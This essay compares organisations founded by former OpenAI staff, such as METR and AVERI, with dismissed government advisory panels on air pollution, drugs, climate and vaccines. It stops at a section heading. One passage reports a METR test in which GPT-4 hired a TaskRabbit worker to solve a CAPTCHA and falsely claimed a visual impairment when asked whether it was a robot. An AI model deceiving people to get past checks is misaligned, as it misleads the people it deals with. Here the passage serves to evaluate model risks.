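# Institutions founded by former AI lab staff, compared with shadow scientific advisory bodies

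## Shadow advisory bodies and the institutions former AI lab staff have founded

An official advisory body is a panel of experts that a government appoints to advise it on a defined question, such as how much of an air pollutant people can breathe without harm. Its members usually keep their posts at universities or hospitals and serve for a fixed term. Officials set the question and supply data. The panel reviews and debates the evidence, then sends a written report to a minister or the head of an agency. The panel has no power to make the decision, and a minister can reject its advice, but doing so is politically risky because journalists, legislators and sometimes judges will ask for the reasons.

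A government that dislikes the advice can also dismiss the advisers, or let their terms lapse and appoint others. The former advisers still have their expertise, and much of the evidence they used is in journals that anyone can read, so they can continue the work without an appointment, and some do. A shadow advisory body is a panel outside government that takes on the task of an official advisory body, often with members who resigned or were dismissed from it. In October 2018, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency disbanded its review panel on particulate matter, the fine soot and dust in the air. A year later, many of the former members reconvened on their own and sent the agency the advice they would have given it.

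Since 2022, some people who worked on safety or policy at AI companies have left and set up organisations that resemble shadow advisory bodies. They now give independent expert judgement on questions they used to handle inside the companies, and decision-makers are free to ignore it. The resemblance is loose, since these founders came from private companies rather than government, but it is close enough to test.

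### What the staff of a frontier lab can see

Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a model's release, a lab's safety staff spend weeks or months testing what it can do and how it misbehaves. They check whether it can help someone break into a computer network, whether it deceives its testers, and whether its safeguards hold when a determined user attacks them. Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation organisation METR, did this kind of work at OpenAI. According to METR's short biography, *Beth Barnes*, she helped the company set safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment (behaviour at odds with what their developers intend) before release.

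Staff in these jobs see models that have not been released and may never be, since a lab can keep a model for its own use. They also see test results that the company doesn't publish and hear the arguments over whether a result is bad enough to delay a launch. Outsiders get the finished product and a technical report. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) reported that customers, businesses and governments therefore have to trust what the labs say about their own tests, and that nobody requires the labs to run the tests or report them to a particular standard. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, told Kahn that the companies more or less write their own rules.

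An employee who resigns loses this view at once and then depends on memory, former colleagues and whatever a lab agrees to show. Labs do show some things to third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a lab's models or safety practices. TIME's August 2026 profile *Beth Barnes* reports that AI companies have given METR access to unreleased models, and that METR placed a member of its staff inside Anthropic. OpenAI followed with a pilot programme in November 2026, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR among the four organisations taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access for outside researchers, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

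### Four institutions and their founders

Here, an "outside institution" is an organisation that former frontier-lab staff founded to forecast, evaluate or propose policy on AI, rather than to build frontier models. This excludes Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, because it builds frontier models. Four institutions matter most for the comparison, and their four founders all worked at OpenAI.

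| Institution | Founder | Role at OpenAI | Left OpenAI | Start of the institution | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Beth Barnes | Safety researcher | 2022 | 2022, as a team within another nonprofit | Evaluation |
| AI Futures Project | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | 2024 | By April 2025 | Forecasting |
| AVERI | Miles Brundage | Policy researcher and adviser | October 2024 | 2025, with a public launch in January 2026 | Policy work on auditing |
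| Guidelight | Page Hedley | Policy and ethics adviser | Before April 2025 | By July 2026 | Policy work |

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is the oldest. It began as ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, although magazine profiles say only that Barnes left OpenAI to found it. METR announced on its site that ARC Evals was finishing its incubation at the center and becoming a separate nonprofit. People also move from outside institutions into government and back to the labs. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, went on to evaluate frontier models for the US government, and the OpenAI Foundation has since announced that he is joining its board and the committee that oversees safety across the company.

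In TIME's *Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes says a big factor in her decision to leave was the chance to speak directly to policymakers and other labs without a company's communications staff having views on what she said. A scientist might give a similar reason for preferring a shadow panel to an official one, where the agency controls the agenda.

Kokotajlo worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, writing accounts of how the coming years might unfold. The AI Futures Project, which he founded, says he called for more transparency from the leading AI companies when he left OpenAI. The organisation is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. A founder's background is a poor guide to the backgrounds of the other staff. The Project's site has biographies of seven people, and only Kokotajlo's mentions a job at a frontier lab. The others came from forecasting, policy fellowships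 and AI safety nonprofits.

Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI, where he most recently advised on how the company should prepare for AI of human-like generality. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes independent third-party audits of frontier labs. Kahn reports that it is not interested in conducting any audits itself. Brundage is slightly less categorical in *The Launch of AVERI*, where he describes a think tank that plans to conduct a few pilot audits to show that they can be done, and then leave most of the work to others. Some AVERI staff also helped write AEF-1, an early standard for independent AI evaluations.

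Less public information is available about Hedley than about the other three. The Associated Press (2025) described Hedley as a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI in a report on former employees who asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it from moving control of its technology from a charity to a for-profit business. Guidelight (Guidelight AI Standards) became more widely known in July 2026, when it helped organise a public statement by lab employees.

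### Forecasting, evaluation and policy work

These organisations do three different kinds of work, and a reader has different grounds for believing each.

Forecasters earn trust through a record of earlier forecasts that people can check against events. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario covering the years 2022 to 2026. The AI Futures Project, which he directs, judges that it held up well. This is a self-assessment, but anyone can repeat it, because the scenario is dated and makes claims about particular years. Scores kept by others are better evidence, and Eli Lifland, one of the Project's research leads, ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a programme at the American research institute RAND. Ministers who wait until a forecast has proved right have waited too long to use it, so in practice they must judge new forecasts by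 earlier ones, which may have concerned easier questions.

Evaluation measures what a model does now. Trust in the results depends on the method, which critics can examine as soon as it is published. An early METR experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4 shows why the details matter. According to TIME's 2024 profile, the model hired a worker through the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker grew suspicious and asked whether the customer was a robot, the model replied that it had a visual impairment. The researchers had to give GPT-4 a hint about how to get round the puzzle, so the experiment was evidence both that the model could deceive and that it could not get far alone. Someone who didn't know about the hint would have overestimated how dangerous the model was in 2023.

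METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, needs the same care. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. TIME reports sceptics' complaints that the tasks come from software engineering and that many real jobs demand a much higher success rate. The same profile cites a 2025 METR study in which AI coding assistants slowed experienced engineers down, a finding that fit poorly with the steep rise on METR's own graph. Barnes is proud of having published both. She has some reason to be, since an evaluator that publishes results that conflict with its own account gives readers grounds to believe its other results. However, evaluators often need the lab's permission to do their work, a weakness that forecasting largely avoids.

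Policy work consists of proposals about what companies or governments should do. Neither later events nor experiments can settle whether a proposal was right the way events settle a forecast, because a proposal rests partly on what people value and which trade-offs they will accept. People trust a proposal for its reasoning, the adviser's lack of a stake in the outcome, and its support among people who otherwise disagree. Brundage seeks support across such disagreements by arguing that independent audits would make sense even if AI were an ordinary technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, and that they become far more urgent for anyone who thinks it is something more. If he is right, a legislator can vote for audits without accepting any forecast about superhuman machines.

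The number of signatures on a statement can overstate support, though. More than 1,200 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", which Guidelight helped to organise. They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary, but did not endorse any particular means of slowing it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* looked at the comments signatories left beside their names and found much less unity than the total suggests. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what form such tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult.

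An organisation can do more than one of these things, and each is then best assessed separately. The AI Futures Project makes forecasts, but it has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that illustrates its recommendation to US policymakers. Lifland's place on a leaderboard is a reason to take the Project's dates seriously, but not to adopt its plan.

### Four grades of uptake

Uptake is what a decision-maker does with a warning, which is a separate question from whether the warning deserves belief. It has four grades: the decision-maker reads the warning, answers it, acts on it, or is legally bound to act on it.

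Reading a warning is the lowest grade of response. METR's graph easily meets it, since TIME notes that AI executives and investors cite the graph. A decision-maker answers a warning by publicly agreeing with it or giving reasons for refusing. OpenAI and Anthropic did so when they endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", as the commentator thezvi recorded in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* the day after the statement appeared. The endorsement required little of the two companies, and the statement was addressed to the US government, not the labs.

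The clearest case of changed conduct is the frontier safety policy, a lab's published commitment to add safeguards when its models reach stated levels of capability. METR says that it prototyped the approach and that many developers later adopted policies built on the idea. METR has an incentive to overstate its influence, but TIME's reporting supports the claim. TIME reports that Barnes worked with Anthropic in the summer of 2023 on its Responsible Scaling Policy, a pledge to pause development beyond certain thresholds until the matching tests and safeguards were in place, and that other labs then took up similar frameworks. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. By 2025 twelve had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All of these commitments were voluntary, so the companies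 can rewrite their policies.

The highest grade is a legal duty to act on a warning, and the nearest case comes from the European Union. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, developers of models posing "systemic risks" need to give external evaluators free access for testing, as Kahn explains. The provision does not oblige a lab to act on what the evaluators find.

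The grades measure influence rather than merit, since a sound warning can go unread and a government can act on a poor one. They put a dismissed panel of air-pollution scientists and a nonprofit in Berkeley on the same scale. The scientists have the longer history, and the government has since made its decision in several of their disputes, so readers can check whether it followed their advice. Judging by the record of shadow advisory bodies, the influence to expect from METR, the AI Futures Project, AVERI and Guidelight depends on how far up the scale the shadow bodies got, what helped them get there, and whether the AI organisations have the same advantages.

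## The record of rival scientific advisory bodies

Shadow advisory bodies usually fail to change policy at first, because a minister who has just dismissed a panel seldom takes its advice a year later. Any influence tends to appear only after some years, once later governments, courts and other authorities have had a chance to use the advice. The best-documented case is the panel of air-pollution scientists that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disbanded in 2018. American law requires the agency to give written reasons for its pollution limits and lets opponents challenge them in court, so outsiders can trace what happened to the panel's advice at each stage.

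### The air-pollution panel

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA administrator to set limits for common pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and to review them every five years. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), an official body with seven members, advises on each review. An administrator who departs from its advice in an important respect must explain why, according to *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court on the limit for fine particles.

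The committee's seven members can't cover every discipline that such a review needs, so the agency had added a panel of 20 specialists for particulate matter. An administrator can replace the committee's members but can't abolish it, because it exists by statute. The panel had no such protection, and Andrew Wheeler, then the acting administrator, disbanded it on 10 October 2018. In *Written Comments from 17 Members of the CASAC PM Review Panel* (2019), former panel members complained that he had done so by press release, without notice.

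Wheeler described the move as streamlining. The EPA had already brought the end of the review forward from 2022 to late 2020, and critics suspected that it wanted a particular result. Reilly (2019) reported in *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help* that the committee's new chairman, Tony Cox, was a consultant who had worked for trade groups in the energy and chemical industries. Cox promised an impartial assessment.

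The dismissed scientists kept writing to the committee, and a year to the day after their dismissal they met again as the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel. All 20 members had served on the old panel. Their chair was Christopher Frey, an environmental engineer at North Carolina State University who had earlier chaired CASAC. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group critical of the Trump administration, hosted the two-day meeting and handled the logistics.

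The panel copied the official procedure closely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' meeting page has an agenda, membership rules, "charge questions" of the kind an agency sets for its advisers, panellists' advance written comments, public comments and video of both days. The panel reviewed the same publicly available draft documents that the EPA had given its official committee. John Bachmann, a former senior official in the agency's air office, provided policy support. But the panel couldn't reproduce the conversation with agency scientists that a normal review allows, which the Union of Concerned Scientists regretted in *The Experts Have Spoken*.

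The disputed limit covered particles up to 2.5 microns across, about a thirtieth of the width of a human hair, which can pass through the lungs into the blood. Since 2012 the EPA had allowed an annual average of 12 micrograms of them per cubic metre of air. The panel advised lowering this to between 8 and 10, and cutting the separate daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30. It sent its letter to Wheeler and presented it to the official committee on 22 October 2019.

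The official committee was in a weak position to reply because it had admitted in writing that it lacked expertise in key disciplines. Bachmann pointed out this admission in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Air Pollution Experts Say Current Standards Must Be Strengthened* (2019). The EPA's career scientists had concluded that the evidence could justify an annual limit as low as 8, so the panel was siding with them against the agency's political leadership. That agreement makes the panel's advice more credible but its separate influence harder to isolate.

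Frey did not expect to persuade Wheeler. He told Reilly that the panel was writing with judicial review in mind and that "the courts may have the last say". In June 2020, after Wheeler had proposed to keep the limit at 12 micrograms, 19 of the scientists published an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *The Need for a Tighter Particulate-Matter Air-Quality Standard* noted that evidence from the previous review had linked particles to early death at 11 micrograms, below the legal limit, and that the EPA itself now attributed tens of thousands of deaths a year to pollution at permitted levels. In a passage highlighted by E&E News, the scientists asked whether courts, which had usually deferred to the official committee, would still do so after the agency had removed its specialists, or would turn to the dismissed panel. Health organisations also cited the panel's letter in *Health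 Orgs Comment EPA PM NAAQS Proposal*, their formal comments on Wheeler's plan.

Wheeler kept the limit at 12 in December 2020. The official committee had split, and he followed the members who thought the evidence was too uncertain to justify a change. Several groups sued, but the judges never answered the scientists' question. After President Biden took office in January 2021, the EPA asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the limit, and the case has been on hold since.

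Within weeks of the change of government, Frey had a job at the EPA, which NC State's *Frey Selected for EPA Science Policy Post* (2021) describes as deputy assistant administrator for science policy. Biden later nominated him to run the agency's research office, and the Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 43 in May 2022 (Environmental Protection Network, *EPN Welcomes Senate Confirmation of ORD Assistant Administrator After 10-Year Vacancy*, 2022). He held that post from 2022 to 2024 while also serving as EPA science adviser, according to Frey (2025). The research office supplies much of the science behind the agency's rules, although the administrator sets the limits.

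The agency also rebuilt its official committee. The seven members announced that June (EPA, 2021) included two from the independent panel, Judith Chow and the new chair, Lianne Sheppard. Two others were holdovers chosen by the Trump administration. The EPA restored a specialist particulate panel as well. A former official who watched that panel's meetings praised its mix of old and new panellists in the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on draft CASAC Comments ISA Supp and PA for PM* (2022).

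This time every member of the committee agreed that 12 was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10, the same range the independent panel had recommended, and a minority recommended 10 to 11. The administrator chose 9 in early 2024.

The shadow panel helped keep a body of expertise together until a willing government arrived. The range it recommended, its chair and two of its members all reappeared in the official process. But the EPA also had new studies, published after the cut-off date of the earlier review. One of the two holdovers on the committee supported a limit of 12 in the first round but changed position in the second, which suggests that the committee's view shifted because of the evidence as well as the new appointments. The Biden EPA would probably have tightened the limit even without a shadow panel, though perhaps more slowly.

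The court record also shows how two administrators could reach such different numbers from overlapping research. In each major study, researchers follow a population with a given average exposure to particles and look for extra illness or death. In 2020 the agency gave weight to the mean of these averages across studies, 13.5 micrograms, and reasoned that a limit of 12 was already below it. In 2024 it used the lowest average in the key studies, 9.3, and set the limit just below that. The choice between the two methods depends on how much caution "an adequate margin of safety" requires, which is partly a matter of judgement.

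Industry groups and a coalition of states challenged the new limit, and by the time the court was ready to rule, the government had changed again. In November 2025 the EPA asked the judges to strike down its own rule, which would have spared it the public procedure normally needed to withdraw one (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). On 26 June 2026 the court unanimously refused. It held that the EPA may tighten a limit between the five-yearly reviews without repeating the full review, that the law forbids the agency to weigh costs when setting a health limit, and that the agency had given adequate reasons for choosing 9.

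The limit of 9 is therefore in force, but it is not yet secure. In July a federal judge in California ordered the EPA to identify by 6 February 2027 the areas that exceed it (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). States with such areas must then plan how to clean them up. The agency gave notice of its intended list on 2 October (EPA, *Particle Pollution Designations for the 2024 Revised Annual PM2.5 NAAQS*), though it still maintained that nobody should implement the limit. Industry groups petitioned the Supreme Court on 28 August (Chemnick, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*, 2026). The Kentucky Attorney General has filed a petition for the states that objects to the EPA's freedom to revise limits early and to the ban on considering costs. Both petitions were unresolved in mid-November (Jones, *PM2.5 violations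 after D.C. Circuit ruling*, 2026).

### Drug harms in Britain

The British case began in October 2009, when the home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed the psychopharmacologist David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Ministers must consult the council before they change a drug's legal class, but they need not follow its advice. In a lecture that year, Nutt had argued that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than several illegal drugs, including cannabis, LSD and ecstasy. He had also criticised the government for moving cannabis into a stricter class against the council's advice. Johnson said that a government adviser could not also campaign against government policy. Five other members of the council resigned over the two weeks after Nutt's dismissal.

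Nutt launched the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs in January 2010 with several former members of the advisory council and early funding from Toby Jackson, a hedge-fund manager. Unlike the American panel, it never fully duplicated the official body. The advisory council continued under a new chair, and ministers still consulted it.

The committee's best-known work is a ranking of drugs by harm. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes a one-day workshop at which committee members and two invited specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine criteria covered harm to the user, such as death and dependence, and seven covered harm to others, such as crime and family breakdown.

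The method, multicriteria decision analysis, combines many such judgements into one number. On each criterion, the group gave the most harmful drug 100 points and scored the others relative to it, down to zero. It then weighted the criteria by comparing the gaps between the least and most harmful drugs on each. For example, it judged whether the gap between the safest and the deadliest drug mattered more or less than the gap between the drug that causes the least crime and the one that causes the most. A drug's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of its criterion.

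| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 |

Alcohol's first place, which made headlines around the world, depends on the second column, harm to others. On harm to users alone, it ranks behind crack, heroin and methamphetamine, which scored 32. Alcohol harms so many other people partly because so many people drink it, which they do partly because it is legal. The total does not mean that a glass of wine is more dangerous than a dose of heroin.

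Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and Carolyn Coulson criticized the use of such rankings in the journal *Addiction* in 2011. They mainly objected that a government can't work out how to classify drugs from even a perfect ranking of harms, because a sensible law depends on what a ban would change, and a drug's present harm already reflects the present law. This is a strong argument against basing policy directly on the ranking. It is weaker against the committee's narrower finding, quoted from its paper in Global Family Doctor's *Alcohol the most harmful drug*, that harm and legal class in Britain matched poorly. Ministers had long defended the classes as a guide to harm, and the ranking was a fair test of that claim.

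In a later European exercise, 40 experts, only two of whom had been at the British workshop, applied the method to 20 drugs and ranked them in a very similar order. But Nutt and Phillips taught the participants the method, so the exercise tested the original group's opinions better than it tested the method itself.

British drug law did not follow the ranking. The government kept ecstasy and LSD in Class A, the strictest category, alongside heroin, and left alcohol outside the system. Later changes mostly added restrictions. Ministers banned khat, a mild plant stimulant, in 2014 and possession of nitrous oxide in 2023, both times against the advice of the official council that Nutt had once chaired. Official status evidently didn't ensure that ministers would follow advice on drugs, so the lack of it can't be the main reason Nutt's committee failed.

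In November 2018 the government adopted one reform Nutt had argued for, allowing specialist doctors to prescribe cannabis-based medicines. But this followed a public campaign by the families of children with severe epilepsy, and ministers relied on reviews by the chief medical officer and the official council. Nutt's dismissal may have had a clearer effect than the committee. In 2010, after scientists protested, the government adopted principles on how ministers should treat independent advisers, including respect for their academic freedom. The committee is now the charity Drug Science, which works mainly on research and public education.

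### Australia's Climate Council

The Australian government set up the Climate Commission in 2011 to explain climate science to the public. Tony Abbott's government abolished it in September 2013, within days of taking office. Its head, the scientist and writer Tim Flannery, relaunched it the following week as the Climate Council with other former commissioners, including the climate scientist Will Steffen and the ecologist Lesley Hughes. They asked the public to pay for it, and small donors gave about A$1 million in little more than a week.

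Crowdfunding freed the council from dependence on the government or any single patron. It also gave the council a reason to stay in the news, since people stop giving to a body they no longer hear about. This pressure did the council little harm at first, because the commission's task had always been public communication. The council continued to publish accessible reports on heatwaves, bushfires and energy, and its experts appeared regularly in the Australian media.

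Its role has widened since then. In 2017 it launched a programme that helps local councils cut emissions, and in 2019 it began to support a group of former fire chiefs who campaign for stronger climate policy. In 2021 it proposed its own targets for Australia, which were to cut emissions by 75% from 2005 levels by 2030 and to reach net zero by 2035. By then it was an advocacy organisation with scientific members, and a government could fairly treat its figures as one side's opening position in a negotiation.

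Australia's national government has not adopted the council's recommendations. Abbott's coalition repealed the country's carbon price in 2014. The Labor government elected in 2022 legislated a 43% cut by 2030, well short of the council's figure, and took advice on later targets from another official body, the Climate Change Authority. Abbott had wanted to abolish the Authority too, but it was created by an Act of Parliament and he could not get the repeal through the Senate. Labor therefore already had a statutory adviser and did not need to bring back the shadow one. In the United States, by contrast, the EPA's specialists had lost their official advisory roles, and the new government reappointed some of them.

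The council may still have affected policy through public opinion. Nobody has separated its contribution from that of the 2019–20 bushfires, the falling price of solar power and the many other groups that campaigned for the same thing.

### Vaccine advice after June 2025

In all three of those disputes, only the national government could act on the main recommendation. In the United States, however, much of the power to act on vaccine advice lies outside the federal government. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should receive which vaccines, and appointed replacements. The dismissed members criticised the decision in a medical journal but did not form a rival committee as a group.

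Outside groups took on the task. The University of Minnesota had launched the Vaccine Integrity Project that April, before the dismissals, with money from a foundation set up by the Walmart heir Christy Walton. Its researchers reviewed the evidence on vaccines against Covid, influenza and the respiratory virus RSV, and presented the results publicly in August. That month the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had published childhood vaccine schedules for decades, issued one that recommended Covid vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months, while the federal schedule left the decision to parents and doctors.

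Doctors could follow the academy's schedule at once. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint recommendations, and several north-eastern states made a similar arrangement. Pennsylvania's pharmacy board voted to let pharmacists rely on medical societies' advice. The main association of health insurers promised that its members would keep covering, until the end of 2026, every vaccine recommended as of 1 September 2025. All this happened within about four months of the dismissals, whereas the new limit came more than four years after the air-pollution panel's letter.

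The outside bodies' speed made access to vaccines less uniform, as a child's access came to depend more on the state and the insurer. These bodies offered a substitute for the official advice, but they could not replace the legal duties attached to it. The Vaccines for Children programme, which buys vaccines for about half of American children, takes its list from the official committee's votes, and federal law ties most insurers' obligation to pay to the same committee. The insurers' own promise to pay was voluntary and had an end date.

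### Independent SAGE

Independent SAGE is mainly a contrast in this comparison, because the British government had not dismissed anyone before the group formed. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, convened it in May 2020, when the official Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) was advising ministers on Covid. King complained that SAGE worked in secret. At first the government would not publish a list of SAGE's members. Some scientists who joined King also sat on subgroups that reported to SAGE at the time. Independent SAGE's members were unpaid, and public donations helped cover its running costs.

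The group held its meetings in public and answered questions from journalists and viewers every week. Martin McKee and other members, writing in *Health Policy* about the group's first year, presented this openness as its chief achievement. They were judging their own work, but anyone can check the recordings. The government published SAGE's membership on the day King's group first met, but newspapers and MPs had been demanding it for weeks, so the group can claim at most part of the credit.

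Independent SAGE was far more combative on policy. It called for the near-elimination of the virus, often under the slogan "zero Covid", and opposed several government decisions to relax restrictions. Critics accused it of advocacy, and some complained that its name led the public to confuse it with the official group. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguishes experts who lay out the range of options from experts who argue for one of them. Both roles are legitimate, but experts who argue for one option while appearing to lay out the range make it hard for the public to tell evidence from preference. Independent SAGE was open about what it wanted, but its name and format lent it the authority of a neutral adviser, and ministers who disliked its conclusions could dismiss it as a campaign.

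The air-pollution panel was less open to that charge. An advocacy group hosted it, and its chair was a fierce critic of the Trump EPA (Reilly and Bogardus, 2021, *Biden picks Trump critic to lead EPA science office*). But it answered a question already set by law, what level of a pollutant protects health, and left the costs and politics to others.

### How advice reached a decision

A change of government is the most powerful route to influence, but a slow one. It helps most when the advice is still usable and the advisers are available for appointment. The independent panel met both conditions, since it had published a numerical range and its experienced members could go straight into official posts. Policy gains made this way can also be reversed. The EPA adopted the limit in 2024 and was asking a court to abolish it less than two years later.

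Courts protected the new limit from that reversal, though not in the way the scientists had hoped. In 2026 the judges asked whether the agency had followed the statute and given adequate reasons. They deferred to its scientific judgement on the rest, without deciding which panel had the better science, and added that the evidence could support figures other than 9. The same deference might have saved the limit of 12 if the earlier lawsuit had gone ahead. A shadow body can therefore use the courts mainly to hold a government to advice that an earlier government has turned into law. Courts also need a law to enforce, and Nutt had no comparable statute to invoke, because British law requires ministers to consult their drug advisers but lets the ministers decide.

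A shadow body's advice can take effect despite a hostile government if other authorities or professional societies already hold some of the relevant power. American states license pharmacists, for example, and a medical society's guidance shapes how its members treat patients. But no British city or medical college could have moved ecstasy out of Class A. It therefore makes sense to ask who besides the government could act on a shadow body's advice before asking how good the advice is.

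Only the air-pollution advice arguably reached the highest grade of uptake, a legal duty to act, and that duty comes from the EPA's own rule. If the administrator had set the 2024 limit at 11 micrograms per cubic meter, the agency would have had no obligation to follow the panel's advice.

These cases also make shadow bodies look more effective than they are. They are well known because the scientists were prominent, the dismissals made news and the organisations lasted long enough to leave a record. A group that met twice, wrote a letter and dissolved is unlikely to appear in any comparison, and many dismissed panels never regroup. When Wheeler disbanded the particulate panel, he also dropped plans for one on ozone, and a year later the Union of Concerned Scientists had still not decided whether to organise a substitute. In June 2019 President Trump ordered agencies to close at least a third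 of the advisory committees they were free to close. A true success rate would have to include all of these, and nobody has compiled the list. Even in this favourable sample, a national government adopted a figure within the range a shadow body had recommended in only one case.

| Body | Founders and link to the official body | Method | Funding | Government's first response | Later adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
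| Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel (US, 2019) | All 20 members of the disbanded panel | Copied the official review, in public | Union of Concerned Scientists hosted it | Kept the limit at 12 in 2020 | Limit of 9 in 2024; upheld in court in 2026, with petitions to the Supreme Court |
| Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs (UK, 2010) | Dismissed chair and members who had resigned | New scoring system for drug harms | Private donor at the start | Left the drug classes as they were | No reclassification traceable to the ranking |
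| Climate Council (Australia, 2013) | Former members of the abolished commission | Continued its public reports, later added advocacy | Mostly small donations at the start | Repealed the carbon price in 2014 | Work with local councils; national targets came from elsewhere |
| Vaccine guidance bodies (US, 2025) | A university project and medical societies | Public evidence reviews and clinical schedules | Foundation gift and the societies' own funds | Went its own way on federal advice | States, doctors and insurers, within months |
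| Independent SAGE (UK, 2020) | Former chief scientific adviser; no dismissed panel | Weekly public briefings | Volunteers and donations | Rejected "zero Covid" | No major policy clearly traceable to it |

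## Where the comparison with AI institutions holds and where it fails

To call METR or AVERI a shadow advisory body is to suggest that its warnings deserve the kind of attention the air-pollution panel eventually got. That follows only if the AI institutions share whatever gave the panel its weight. The argument rests on five premises about a shadow body:

1. Its members held a recognised advisory role.
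2. It can see much the same evidence as the official panel.
3. It keeps the official panel's remit and method.
4. A public authority must answer it, or may have to.
5. The people it judges do not pay it.

Even the real shadow bodies fell short on some of these premises. For example, the Climate Council moved away from its original remit, and no British minister had a duty to reply to Nutt's committee. Falling short on one premise therefore weakens the comparison but does not invalidate it. An evaluator, a forecaster and a policy institute fall short on different premises.

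### A recognised role

The EPA had chosen the members of its particulate panel openly and for expertise it had requested, so it could hardly claim they were unqualified when it dismissed them.

The founders of the AI institutions were employees of OpenAI, which hired them for its own purposes, told the public little about their work, and could overrule them without giving reasons. Barnes, Kokotajlo and Brundage also resigned, so their departures alone don't show that the company was getting rid of unwelcome advice.

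The founders' old jobs still give readers some reason to trust their work. Barnes tested models at OpenAI, and METR tests models now, so her experience is directly relevant. Kokotajlo's old job matters less because readers can check the record of his forecasts. Brundage's policy proposals have no such record, so his old job matters more.

Evaluators have since gained some recognition. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave METR as his example of a suitable evaluator. But this recognition comes largely from the companies they evaluate, whereas the air-pollution scientists got theirs from a public authority.

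### Who holds the evidence

The largest structural difference is that a government panel advises a public body, mostly on published science. In the air-pollution dispute, the EPA made the decision, the pollution came from power stations, factories and vehicles, and university researchers had published most of the studies. Wheeler could end the panel's official meetings and its conversations with agency staff, but its members could still read the studies.

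A frontier lab is a private company that builds the model, decides whether to release it, and owns the evidence needed to judge the lab, including the test results. If the lab shuts an evaluator out, the evaluator loses access to that evidence, and no rival panel can reconstruct the work from published sources.

Some of the pollution evidence was confidential too. Two large American studies that linked fine particles to early death relied on private health records, and industry groups demanded to see the data. The researchers gave access to the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and vehicle makers fund jointly. Its team reanalysed both studies and largely confirmed them in 2000. Outsiders can therefore accept a check on confidential evidence if they trust whoever examines it. But the original researchers had already published their findings and had no product whose launch depended on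 the result.

Labs have reasons for secrecy that air-pollution researchers lack. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how it trains its models and how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators a great deal and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Both concerns are plausible, but a company that decides which information they cover can also use them to hide embarrassing material.

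METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that readers can lose access to important evidence even when nobody acts in bad faith. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. They must still take much of the reasoning on trust, whereas readers of the air-pollution panel's letter could look up the studies.

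Forecasters and policy institutes depend less on this kind of access. The AI Futures Project can work from published test results, company announcements and spending on computer chips. Its readers can check these too, though a lab's own planners see more. Someone designing an audit can learn a lot from the public rules for accountants and safety inspectors. A policy institute comes closest to the air-pollution panel in this respect because its work needs less confidential information.

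### The remit and the method

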